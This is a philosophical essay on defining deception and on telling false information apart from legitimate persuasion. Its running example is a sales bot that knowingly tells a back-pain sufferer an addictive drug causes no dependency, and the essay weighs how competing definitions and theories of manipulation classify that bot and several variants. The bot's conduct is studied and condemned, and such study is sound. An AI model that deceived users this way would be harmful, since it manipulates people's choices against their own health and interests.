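# Deception as Successful Influence Through False Information

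## The painkiller website and the terms for describing it

Deception is leading someone to believe something that one believes to be false. Liars, forgers, bluffing card players and sellers who hide a defect all do it. Philosophers have long argued about its exact definition. Logicians and computer scientists have taken up the question too, partly because companies and political campaigns now use programs to send messages meant to change what people buy or do.

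One approach defines deception as influencing what another person chooses to do by giving them false information. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach around a short story.

John has back pain and looks for help on websites that give medical advice and also sell drugs. A bot, a program that writes to visitors, messages him to offer a drug at a fair price. It tells him that the drug is an excellent remedy that will take away all his pain, and that he can use it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John believes this, buys the drug and starts taking it. The bot, however, knows that the drug is addictive and that the addiction has serious health consequences. John's wife, Ann, later learns that the pills are dangerous and removes all of them from the closet, so John does not take the drug.

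Bonnet and colleagues call the first half of the story deception, by which they mean "successful influencing by providing false information". The bot claims that the drug relieves back pain and that it causes no dependency, and it knows the second claim is false. The story doesn't specify whether the first is true, but it may well be, as many addictive painkillers do relieve back pain. John may therefore have got one true belief and one false belief from the same message.

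The story comes from a paper by Grégory Bonnet, Christopher Leturc, Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor. It appeared in *Deceptive AI* (2021), a volume of 12 papers, chosen from 16 submissions, from two workshops held alongside large artificial intelligence conferences in August 2020 and August 2021. Bonnet and colleagues were worried about automated persuaders, which are systems that try to influence people's choices through messages on behalf of a sender whose economic or political goals may not match the readers' interests. Such a system may present fake information, or lead people into purchases and votes that they come to regret. Bonnet and colleagues thought that regulators and other programs would need to distinguish between the different ways of influencing people in order to respond adequately. They also allowed that deception can sometimes protect somebody, which is another reason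 not to condemn all influence under a single term.

Two of the four, Leturc and Bonnet, had already encountered the lack of a definition in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (2020). The paper considers reputation systems, in which participants report on one another so that newcomers know whom to trust. A participant who lies in those reports can steer others towards partners of his choosing. Researchers had studied how to exploit such systems and how to build more robust ones, but Leturc and Bonnet found no work in formal logic that modelled what manipulation is.

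### Agents, beliefs and influence

An agent here is anything that has information, prefers some outcomes to others and chooses between actions. John, Ann, the company behind the website and the bot are all agents under this definition, which does not require consciousness. Bonnet and colleagues use mental vocabulary for machines as a convenient shorthand. The bot's "knowledge" that the drug is addictive, for example, might just be an entry in a product database that the bot could have used to write a different message.

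A belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, even if it is false. An agent can know only what is true. The bot can know that the drug is addictive, since it is, but John cannot know that the drug is harmless, however sure he feels. A choice is the selection of one action from those open to the agent at the time.

To influence someone is to act so that this other agent, using its own judgment, makes a certain choice. The idea that the influenced agent still chooses comes from Lorini and Sartor (2014), who wanted to explain in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* how one person can determine what another does without taking away the other's freedom. They used the philosopher G. E. Moore's idea that a person acts freely if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. A choice can be free in this sense and still be predictable. If Ann knows what John likes and how he makes decisions,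 she can arrange his circumstances so that he will pick a particular option for his own reasons. Lorini and Sartor therefore say that one agent influences another to do something when the first ensures that every rational choice of the second will lead to it. Forcing a pill into John's mouth would not be influence, since John would not have chosen anything.

Persuasion means deliberately creating or maintaining a belief in another agent, whether the belief is true or false. The persuader is the agent who tries to do this, and the target is the agent whose belief the persuader tries to create or maintain. If John had already believed that modern painkillers are harmless when he arrived at the website, a message that kept him convinced would still have been persuasion.

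Leturc and Bonnet clarify the word "deliberately" with the example of a driver who crashes his car on purpose to collect the insurance money and, without planning to, kills someone on the road. He caused both the crash and the death, but only the crash was deliberate. In their view, an agent must at least know about an effect for it to be deliberate, and the side effects of a deliberate act are not automatically deliberate. The bot's message was deliberate, and so was the belief it produced in John, because the sale depended on that belief. It is less clear whether the addiction was deliberate. The bot knew the addiction would follow, whereas the driver did not know he would kill someone, but a seller gains nothing from a customer's ill health as such. The act can be deliberate persuasion even if nobody intended the harm.

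### From message to outcome

In John's case, persuasion leads to influence in four steps: the bot sends a message, John forms a belief, he makes a choice because of that belief, and an outcome follows. Any of these steps can fail. Bonnet and colleagues give a good idea of how by listing nine assumptions they use to prove that the bot influences and deceives John and that Ann influences him afterwards. Most of the assumptions concern what the bot knows, and together they list what it needs.

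The message has to reach John. If he closes the page too early, or a filter on his computer blocks the text, nothing further happens. Bonnet and colleagues assume that the bot knowingly makes its suggestion, that John is aware of the suggestion, and that the bot knows he will be.

Then John has to believe it. A message can be a lie without deceiving anybody, a point built into the account of van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*. They treat a lie as an utterance that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intent to deceive, and they count the deceit as successful only if the addressee believes the lie afterwards. How likely that is depends on the addressee. In the abstract of a talk in DeceptECAI2020's *Program* (2020), the logician Hans van Ditmarsch distinguished hearers by how they treat a claim that conflicts with what they already believe. Suppose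 John had once read that painkillers of this sort are addictive. A credulous John would accept the bot's claim anyway and end up believing two things that contradict each other. A skeptical John would keep his earlier belief and reject the claim. A belief-revising John would accept the claim and drop whatever stood in its way, so that a well-founded belief would give way to a false one. (If John had no prior opinion and the claim fitted with everything else he believed, all three would take the bot's word for it.)

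Believing the bot does not guarantee that John will choose the drug. He might believe every word and still decide that it costs too much, or that he can live with the pain. Bonnet and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Their John regards an outcome as good exactly when he is free of both pain and addiction, and he judges each option by the best result he considers plausible. The bot knows this about him. John also comes to believe that his pain will go away if he takes the drug and *only* if he takes it. This goes beyond the message in the story, since an excellent remedy need not be the only one. If John thought a week of rest would work just as well, he could believe everything the bot told him and still not take the drug. So a persuader who wants to be sure of the choice also has to shape the target's beliefs about the alternatives.

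Bonnet and colleagues also assume that John is able not to take the drug. If he were going to take it whatever the bot wrote, perhaps because he had promised his doctor, the bot would not have influenced his choice. They analyse his choice to take the drug, not to buy it, and in the formal version he has it from the start. This simplifies the proofs but leaves out the purchase, which is presumably what a seller cares about most.

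Finally, Bonnet and colleagues assume that the bot knows that taking the drug leads to addiction and that addiction is bad for John. But the outcome could be different. John might stop after two pills. Or the product data might be mistaken and the drug harmless, in which case the bot would have persuaded him of something true while believing it to be false, and it would not strictly have known that the drug leads to addiction.

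A break in the chain usually prevents every later link but leaves the earlier ones in place. If John believes the message and then buys nothing, the bot has still given him a false belief. Definitions of deception differ on whether the bot has deceived him in that case.

### What Ann does

In the story, Ann removes the pills rather than trying to change John's belief by telling him what she had learned. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation, which is influence by adding or removing options, with no need to change the target's beliefs.

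The term is used in research on groups of agents, often programs, that interact under rules. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe two broad ways a designer can get agents to follow a rule. Regimentation makes the rule impossible to break. Enforcement leaves violation possible but attaches a consequence to it, such as a punishment. Regimentation makes behaviour more predictable but reduces flexibility, and it is not always possible. They mention the rule that readers must return library books within two weeks. A library can fine people who keep a book longer, but it cannot make it impossible for them to do so.

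Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* gives an everyday example, a greyed-out item in a software menu that the user can see but not select. It also retells an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two machine gunners must hold off an enemy until reinforcements arrive, but each is better off running away. Their army can chain them to their guns, which removes the option of running. It can shoot deserters, which leaves the option but changes its consequences. Or it can train them in loyalty to their comrades, which changes what they want.

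Ann's removal of the pills corresponds to the chains in the gunners' case. Threatening to move out if John took another pill would have been a sanction. Telling him the truth about the drug has no counterpart there, because the gunners already understand their situation and John does not. He wants to be free of both pain and addiction, and those preferences need no correction. The only flaw in his reasoning is a false premise he got from the bot.

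Lorini and Sartor illustrate influence through options with two people choosing in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. The first person eats the apple, so the second takes the banana instead. Her choice has changed, though nobody has told her anything about the fruit and her preferences are the same. John's situation after Ann's visit to the closet is more extreme. The second person still has two fruits to choose between, but in the formal version of John's story, his only remaining option is to do nothing. Bonnet and colleagues treat a sole remaining option as automatically rational, so Ann's act meets their definition of influence. One might reasonably object that an agent with only one option is hardly choosing by its own judgment any more.

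Ann does change at least one of John's beliefs, because once he opens the closet he believes that it is empty. But she doesn't change his belief about the drug. As far as the story goes, John still thinks that the pills are safe, so he has good reason to order more from the website, and Ann would then have to empty the closet again. If she had convinced him that the drug was addictive, he would have had his own reason to stop, though she would first have had to get him to trust her word over the bot's.

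Besides persuading John, the website offered the drug for sale, which gave him an option he may not have had before. Bonnet and colleagues count adding options as regimentation too. An honest pharmacy also adds this option, so this part of the website's influence cannot be what was wrong with it.

### What the story leaves to explain

The first thing to explain is what made the bot's act deception and not just bad advice. John's purchase and the harm are not enough to explain this, because people also buy dangerous things from honest sellers, and a salesman who thought the drug was safe could have sent the same message with the same results.

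An honest seller would also have wanted John's money and might also have tried to persuade him, but presumably would have told him about the risk of dependency. John might then have bought nothing, or he might have bought a week's supply and stopped there.

The honest sale of a harmless drug and the dishonest sale of an addictive one may look identical to John up to the moment of purchase. He may read the same words, form the same belief and make the same choice in both cases, so a formal model that recorded only his beliefs and actions would describe both sales in the same way. The modeller has to distinguish them by adding what the seller believed about the drug and what the seller expected John to believe after reading the message. Distinguishing either sale from what Ann did also requires the modeller to track the options John had, independently of what he believed about them.

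## What counts as deception: false belief, intention and success

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false". On that definition, an honest salesman who wrongly thought the drug was safe would have deceived John just as the bot did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), by the philosopher James Edwin Mahon, gives other cases in which the definition seems too broad. A white object can look red in a certain light and cause a false belief without anybody having done anything. In another case, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks it is about C. S. Lewis. In a third, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her.

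Some philosophers call all of this deceiving. Many others use "deceive" only for something done on purpose, and "mislead" for causing false beliefs in general. Their traditional definition adds two conditions to the dictionary's. To deceive is to *intentionally* cause someone to have a false belief that one *knows or believes to be false*. Under this definition, the bot still counts as deceiving, but the honest salesman doesn't, because he believes what he tells John.

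In a 2010 book, the philosopher Thomas Carson proposed several variants of the traditional definition. Under the most relevant one, a person can deceive without believing the claim is false, as long as he does not believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is actually dangerous. Michael has deceived Gertrude under Carson's variant but not under the traditional definition.

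### Deceiving and lying

"Deceive" is a success verb, like "cure" or "persuade". It applies only when a particular result occurs, in this case a false belief. If John doesn't believe the bot's message, the bot has tried to deceive him and failed.

On the traditional definition, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, as in the account of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, so "lie" is not a success verb.

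People can also deceive without lying, since deceiving does not require a statement. They can wear a wedding ring when they are unmarried, or pack a suitcase in plain view so that a thief will think the house will soon be empty. Two gangsters who suspect that the police are tapping their telephone can deceive the listeners by discussing a delivery that will never take place, even though neither is speaking to the police.

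A deceptive statement can be true. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from two linguists, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a misleading truth or a palter, meaning a true statement made so that the hearer infers something false. Mary has not lied on the traditional definition, but if her boyfriend concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

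Whether one can lie without even trying to deceive is more controversial. Carson thinks one can. He imagines a witness who testifies falsely that he did not see the defendant commit a murder, because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness doesn't need the jury to believe him. Fallis (2015) argues that such bald-faced lies are not deceptive. Mahon is less sure about Carson's account of the case. In *Lying and Deception*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he points out that for Carson a liar guarantees the truth of what he says, and that guaranteeing something normally means inviting others to believe it, so it is hard to see how the witness can invite the jury to believe him without intending that they do. This dispute makes little difference to John's case, because the bot could plainly succeed only if John believed it.

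### Must the belief be false?

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards interrogate Pablo Ibbieta about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he says Gris is in the cemetery. By bad luck, Gris really is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied on the traditional definition, but he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because they came to believe something true.

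Bonnet and colleagues would classify the case differently, because they formally define deception as persuading someone of a claim that one believes to be false, whether or not it is false. Ibbieta meets this definition, and so would the bot if the drug turned out to be harmless.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a defender of the traditional definition can say that the guards and John are both deceived about the speaker, though not about the subject. The guards also came to believe, falsely, that Ibbieta was telling them what he thought. Similarly, if John bought a harmless drug from a bot that took it to be addictive, he would be right that the drug was harmless but wrong that the seller was honest.

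A similar approach helps with the persuader who has no opinion on whether his claim is true. On the traditional definition, a seller could apparently avoid deceiving anyone by never looking at the safety data, since he would then neither know nor believe that his claim was false. Carson's variant closes this loophole. Bonnet and colleagues call such cases "smooth-talking" and treat them as weaker than deceiving. But the traditional definition may already cover much of what is wrong here. Carson describes someone who believes a claim, knows of serious reasons to doubt it, and wants his audience to think that the evidence is strong and unambiguous. In his review, Mahon agrees that this is attempted deception about the evidence. A seller who announces that a drug is safe usually implies that he has some grounds for saying so. If he knows that he has none, he is trying to create a belief that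 he knows to be false.

In *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), Mahon keeps the stricter requirement that the deceiver know or truly believe that the target's belief is false.

### Must the deception be intended?

The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, mistakenly believing they were there. Mele says he unintentionally deceived his son, in an ordinary sense of the word. After all, we say "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" means "mistaken". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* makes the same argument with a father who misreads an encyclopedia article and passes on the error.

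Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, replies that the argument needs a hidden premise that deceiving and causing a false belief are the same thing. They are not, because misperceiving or miscalculating also causes false beliefs. However, he agrees with Mele that it sounds wrong to say someone deceived *by accident* or *by mistake*, though there may be ways of misleading someone that are neither accidental nor intended.

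Krstić's model case is the firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and females of their own kind flash back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes copy this answer and eat the males that come down to them. A *Photuris* female presumably does not intend to give anybody a false belief, but it is no accident that the male is misled, because misleading males is how her flashing came to bring her food. Krstić therefore says that misleading is the *function* of her signal. A behaviour's function, in his sense, is roughly what it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted.

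Krstić argues that people, too, sometimes deceive without intending to. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils, which made them look more attractive. According to more recent research, wide pupils attract because they are a sign of sexual arousal. The women could not have known this, so they did not intend to give a false impression of arousal, but Krstić thinks the practice worked because it gave that impression. He calls such behaviour *deceptive* and reserves *deceitful* for cases in which the person means to mislead.

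One could answer that people in these cases do intend to mislead, though indirectly. A man who bombs a bus to kill his wife also intends, in a sense, the deaths of the other passengers, because he foresees and accepts them. This answer may work for a job candidate who puts on a confident persona that he knows to be false, but it does not work for the Venetians, who did not foresee that they would mislead anyone. Krstić also considers the charge that he argues in a circle by using the cases to support his theory and the theory to classify the cases. He replies that rival theories of animal deception classify the cases in the same way. That shows that the cases resemble animal deception, but it gives little reason to abandon the view that human deception is different and centrally involves intention.

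The choice of definition matters more for websites than for cosmetics. Suppose a company tries out a hundred automatically written messages and keeps the one that sells the most pills. That message sells best because it happens to give readers the impression that the drug is harmless, but nobody at the company has read it closely. It is hard to identify a deceiver under the traditional definition. On Krstić's account, the message's function is to mislead, and visitors who fall for it have been deceived.

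### Must the belief be new?

The traditional definition, taken literally, covers only a target who acquires a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose paper of 1977 much of the later debate draws on, thought that this was too narrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, a deceiver can do any of four things to a target:

- cause him to acquire a false belief
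- cause him to keep a false belief that he would otherwise have given up
- cause him to lose a true belief
- prevent him from acquiring a true belief

They call the first two positive deception and the last two negative deception. Each can also happen by omission, when the deceiver merely lets it happen, so there are eight kinds.

Sustaining a false belief is the easiest addition to the definition to accept, because a message that settles John's doubts about his false belief in a drug harms him in the same way as one that creates the belief. One variant of Carson's definition includes this case, as do the definitions by Mahon and by Bonnet and colleagues.

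Keeping someone from acquiring a true belief is less clearly deception. Suppose the website's owner hides every page on which John could have read about dependency, and John never forms an opinion about it. He is ignorant but not mistaken. Mahon points out that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga, and he would say that someone in John's position is "in the dark" and not deceived. Even Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because few people who buy a medicine have no opinion on whether it is dangerous. If John reasons that a seller would surely have mentioned a serious risk, he has formed a false belief because of the silence, and the case becomes one of positive deception.

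This is presumably why omissions divide people who otherwise agree. Carson describes a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption she knows her client could claim. He says that she deceives the client, because the client expects to be told about such things and will conclude that there is nothing more to save. Mahon objects in his review that this expectation does not by itself show that she *intended* the client to conclude this, since she might only have been withholding information. Fallis emphasises in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths and strategic silences can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

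### Must the belief come from evidence?

If Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben wakes up believing there are vampires in England, Andrew has intentionally caused a belief he knows to be false, but most people would not say he has deceived Ben. Mahon therefore requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on the basis of which the target forms or keeps the belief. If Andrew instead convinces Ben by writing a book that purports to prove the existence of vampires, he has deceived him. *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) states a similar condition, that the deceiver provides evidence she believes to be fake or insufficient.

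Carson is willing to drop the condition, and offers definitions with and without it. He seems to have partly persuaded his opponent, Mahon, who concedes in his review that operating on a sleeping person's brain should at least be "up for consideration" as deception.

Under the version of this condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Andrew does not deceive Ben if he merely gets him to read somebody else's book about vampires, because Andrew did not create the evidence. By the same reasoning, a bot that sent John a link to a study it knew to be fraudulent would not have deceived him if another company had written the study. That is hard to accept, and it would be more natural to say that choosing which evidence reaches the target is also a way of bringing evidence about.

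Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, thinks that a definition of deception must rule out more than brain surgery. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm, and the public comes to believe that they are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. Somebody selling a house makes it smell of pine, and buyers overestimate its value. In both cases someone deliberately causes a false belief, and the target's judgment is involved, but Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception because a colour or a smell is not a claim. In his view, a deceiver feeds false data to a judgment that is working normally, while this kind of manipulator makes the judgment itself work badly. Cohen concludes that deception requires communicating a falsehood, and that this falsehood must directly convince the target.

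This puts some misleading truths outside deception. Suppose one shop announces a three percent surcharge for credit cards. The owner of a neighbouring shop charges the same but calls the difference a cash discount, expecting people to think his shop is cheaper. Cohen classifies him as a manipulator rather than a deceiver. Mary's answer about Valentino still counts as deception, because Cohen treats a true sentence as communicating a falsehood when a competent listener would take it to imply something false.

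In *Deceiving versus manipulating*, Fallis argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear instances of deception, and that a definition based on evidence better separates deception from manipulation. Cohen's pills example does show that deception requires more than intentionally causing a false belief. It is less obvious that deception requires a falsehood, since a seller who quotes ten true testimonials and omits a thousand complaints has said nothing false but has still supplied misleading evidence.

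### Belief success and choice success

A swindler writes to tell you that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and that you need only pay the transfer fee. Krstić uses this example to distinguish the false belief, which makes this deception, from the payment, which is the swindler's reason for deceiving people. You might believe the letter but send nothing because you don't have the money, or you might see through it and send the money anyway out of pity. Krstić says that you have been deceived only in the first case.

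A persuader has *belief success* if the target forms or keeps the false belief, and *choice success* if the target also chooses differently because of it. The payment made out of pity is neither, since no false belief led to it.

The dictionary, the traditional definition, all of Carson's variants and the formal definition of Bonnet and colleagues require only belief success. But Bonnet and colleagues' description in words, "successful influencing by providing false information", also requires choice success, since influence includes the target's choice. Their two definitions give the same result for John only because he both believes the bot and takes the drug.

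Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who mean different things by "deception" risk arguing past each other. The table below shows how easily this could happen with six variants of the website story. Each row changes one feature of the original, and the answers concern only John's belief that the drug causes no dependency, not his beliefs about the seller. In the row on misleading truths, the website says "No customer has ever reported dependency", which is true because the drug went on sale yesterday.

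| Variant | Dictionary | Traditional definition | Carson's variant | Bonnet and colleagues, formal | Bonnet and colleagues, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller sincerely believes the false claim | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if read literally |
| The seller does not care whether the claim is true, and it is false | Yes | No | Yes | No (smooth-talking) | Yes, if read literally |
| The seller states only misleading truths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly modelled | Unclear |
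| The seller believes the claim false, but it is true | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| John does not believe the claim | No | No | No | No | No |
| John believes the claim but does not buy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two answers marked "if read literally" come from the wording, which mentions false information but not whether the seller believes it. Bonnet and colleagues surely did not mean to call an honest mistake deception, since they stress that the bot knew the drug was addictive. Leaving out misleading truths is a more serious gap. They say they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth, though it is an obvious strategy for a seller who wants to avoid false claims.

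The bottom row gives a reason to prefer belief success as the test for deception. Two visitors might read the same message and believe it equally, but only one buys the drug, because the other's bank card has expired. If deception required choice success, the seller would have deceived only the buyer, although he did the same thing to both visitors and left them with the same false belief. Choice success is still worth recording separately, because only the buyer may become addicted to the drug.

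## How false information differs from legitimate persuasion

John reasons well from what he reads on the website, and a conscientious pharmacist selling a harmless drug could have led him through the same steps. Legitimate persuasion uses information and reasons that the persuader believes are sound and that the target can assess. The pharmacist's persuasion would have met this standard, but the bot's did not, because the bot knew that its claim about dependency was false. It's not obvious why this difference matters so much, since the bot appealed to John's reason just as the pharmacist would have.

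The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 2012 essay that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative as long as the person's rationality is involved. A reply, *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014), calls this incomplete at best, because many factors influence a rational decision only implicitly. John's case poses a simpler problem for Dennett, because John's rationality is involved when he considers a plain sentence about a drug and acts on it. Dennett could still say that the bot lied, but he would need another explanation of why the lie was wrong.

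### The argument from the target's own choice

One explanation is that the bot made John's decision for him. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is the target's own only if it answers to reasons as they are.
2. False information replaces those reasons with the persuader's.
3. So the persuader decides through the target.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo defends a similar view of manipulation in general. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit their targets' ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off, so the target's own deliberation helps the manipulator succeed. On this view, John's good reasoning does not excuse the bot, because the bot's deception relied on it.

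It seems too strict to require that a choice respond to the actual reasons for it to be the person's own. If John had taken the drug by mistake after misreading a leaflet, nobody would deny that the choice was his. Sarah Buss similarly argues that deception and manipulation don't take away the victim's ability to choose, and usually depend on it. In her view, victims who can still choose are still autonomous.

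The reply is that a choice can be one's own in more than one sense. John's choice was his in that he made it and could have done otherwise. But he also made it to get something, and a false belief can make a person worse at getting what he wants even when it leaves his values and powers of reasoning intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this too is a loss of some form of autonomy. It is certainly a loss to John, who wanted to avoid addiction and chose it unknowingly. Misreading the leaflet would have caused him the same loss, so the premise, understood this way, does not separate deception from honest error. It doesn't have to, because only deception gives someone else control over his choice.

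Philosophers also disagree about which reasons should guide a choice: the ones a person has from his own point of view, the ones he would have if he knew everything, or moral ones. This disagreement is a serious problem for a general theory, but it matters little in John's case, because his own preferences and the facts about the drug already count against taking it.

A single false premise can replace John's reasons if his choice depends on it. His back really hurts, and the drug may really relieve the pain. The bot supplied only one false premise. But with the true premise, John would have reached the opposite conclusion, so the bot determined his conclusion by supplying the false one. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

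An honest seller also chooses her words for their effect, but what she says depends on the facts. Moti Gorin, in the working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, points out that someone engaged in rational persuasion will typically stop if she realises that her argument is unsound, even if her listener hasn't noticed and is going along with it. If the pharmacist learned tonight that the drug was addictive, she would tell tomorrow's customers something else. The bot already has this information, but it makes no difference to what John hears, which depends on what sells.

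"Decides" is a strong word for what the bot does. In the formal version of the story, the bot knows John's preferences so well that his choice is settled once he believes the message, but a real website only makes a purchase more likely. If a false claim raises the share of visitors who buy from two percent to three, about one buyer in three bought because of the claim, and nobody can tell which ones.

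The argument also doesn't cover the visitor with the expired bank card. The bot has only belief success with him, so it has not decided anything through him. If it also wronged him, which seems plausible, the wrong must lie in what it did to his beliefs. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, separates two kinds of respect we owe people. One is respect for them as thinkers, which he calls respect for their epistemic autonomy, and the other is respect for them as people who run their own lives.

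The argument also assumes that deciding through another person is wrong. Buss doubts that an autonomous person would reject all influence of this kind. She says that much manipulation and deception is harmless or even valuable, and that romantic love may need a good deal of it. A defender can answer that people in love more or less accept such influence, while John would never have agreed to the bot's influence. Breakey proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it cannot work when the target understands and consents to it. But a surprise party also fails this test, so a better question is whether the target would agree to being treated this way in general.

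Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. In John's case, this might be a right over his own body, or over his money if the pills were merely useless. She would have more trouble explaining why a lie is wrong if it harms neither the target's health nor their finances. She would need to identify a right that the lie infringes and independent grounds for thinking that people have it. A right not to have others decide through us is an obvious candidate, but it would bring her view very close to the argument above.

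### Where theories of manipulation draw the line

Most philosophical work on illegitimate influence concerns manipulation, a disputed wider category that many authors take to include deception. Some manipulation isn't deceptive, as when a child openly nags his parents for an ice cream. *Manipulative Actions* points out that if all manipulation were deceptive, it would not need a separate moral analysis. Theories of manipulation are useful here because each is an attempt to identify what legitimate persuasion has that other influence lacks.

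The most popular account of manipulation is that it *bypasses or subverts* the target's reason. Bypassing fits imaginary cases, such as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that works without the viewer thinking about it, but not the website, whose message works through John's deliberation. It also covers too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, mentions smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both influence people without giving them reasons, but hardly anyone would call them manipulative in ordinary cases. Subverting reason is closer to what the bot does, but John reasons correctly. The only fault is in the information he reasons from, and a theory that condemns the bot has to be based on that fault.

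Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, meaning that the target is not aware of how someone is influencing him and could not easily become aware of it. John can see the message and presumably knows that somebody wants his money, but he doesn't know that he is acting on a falsehood, so the website's influence counts as hidden. The usual objection is that much manipulation is open. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees what is happening. The "could not easily" condition raises a different problem. If John could have looked the drug up in a minute, the influence would apparently not have been hidden. It is odd for this to make the lie more acceptable, since the bot would have sent the same message with the same knowledge.

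Noggle's own theory is that manipulators try to induce *faulty mental states*. Beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, such as that a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make the target fall short of what the manipulator takes these ideals to be. The website's message is a clear case, because the bot tries to produce a belief that it knows to be false. A salesman who believes the same script isn't manipulating anyone, and by the traditional definition he isn't deceiving anyone either. The theory also covers ways a website could manipulate visitors without false claims, such as frightening them about a harmless twinge.

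Cohen objects with the story of a shrewd beggar. The beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father gives, acting on his own values and without any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Cohen thinks the beggar has still manipulated him. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds cases of pressure, such as a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats his terrible cooking. In more recent work, Noggle answers that pressure also induces a mistake, namely acting against one's better judgment. These objections suggest that the theory covers too little of manipulation, but they give no reason to think it is wrong about deception.

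Gorin argues that manipulative influence *fails to track reasons*. In his published definition, which Cohen quotes, one person manipulates another if he deliberately and without coercion influences her to do something, and any of four conditions holds:

- he believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it
- he believes that she has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates him
- her sufficient reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act in the light of some other reason
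- he uses means that do not reliably track reasons

The bot meets the first condition, since it knows enough to conclude that John would be better off without the drug. Cohen objects that the last condition would count a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder as manipulation. The objection seems right, but a seller's factual claims are different because people rely on them to find out what reasons they have.

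Klenk defines manipulators by a lack of care rather than a bad aim: they are people who do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the target. This helps explain how the company in the previous section, which keeps whichever of a hundred messages sells the most pills, can be manipulative even though nobody there intends a false belief. The company chose its message without caring whether it reveals anything true about the drug.

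Cohen concludes that manipulation has no definition. In his 2025 book he treats it as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that count include getting into the target's head, exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The website has several of these features, since it exploits a man in pain, hides a risk, and harms him.

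But Cohen also holds that one can deceive people without manipulating them. In his example, a grumpy man who doesn't want to talk is waiting at a street corner when a passerby asks whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" Cohen doesn't consider this manipulative, because the lie takes no insight into the passerby's mind. The bot's statement that the drug causes no dependency may not have taken much insight either. If Cohen is right, one can't show that the bot acted wrongly just by calling it manipulative, particularly as he thinks that manipulation is not even typically bad. The objection to false information has to hold whether or not the bot was manipulative, as it does in the argument about whose choice it was.

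The table below applies four theories to the original story and five variants. These four give more or less definite answers. The table leaves out Cohen's theory, which gives only degrees, and Klenk's, which mostly agrees with Gorin's here. The entries are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Fails to track reasons (Gorin) |
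|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot's claim that the drug causes no dependency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales exaggeration that nobody takes literally | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| A sincere seller holds back true evidence that might mislead John | No | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps |
| A seller says nothing about a serious side effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A truthful seller recommends the right drug but cares only about the commission | No | No | No | Yes |
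| Ann lies to John to stop him taking the pills | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

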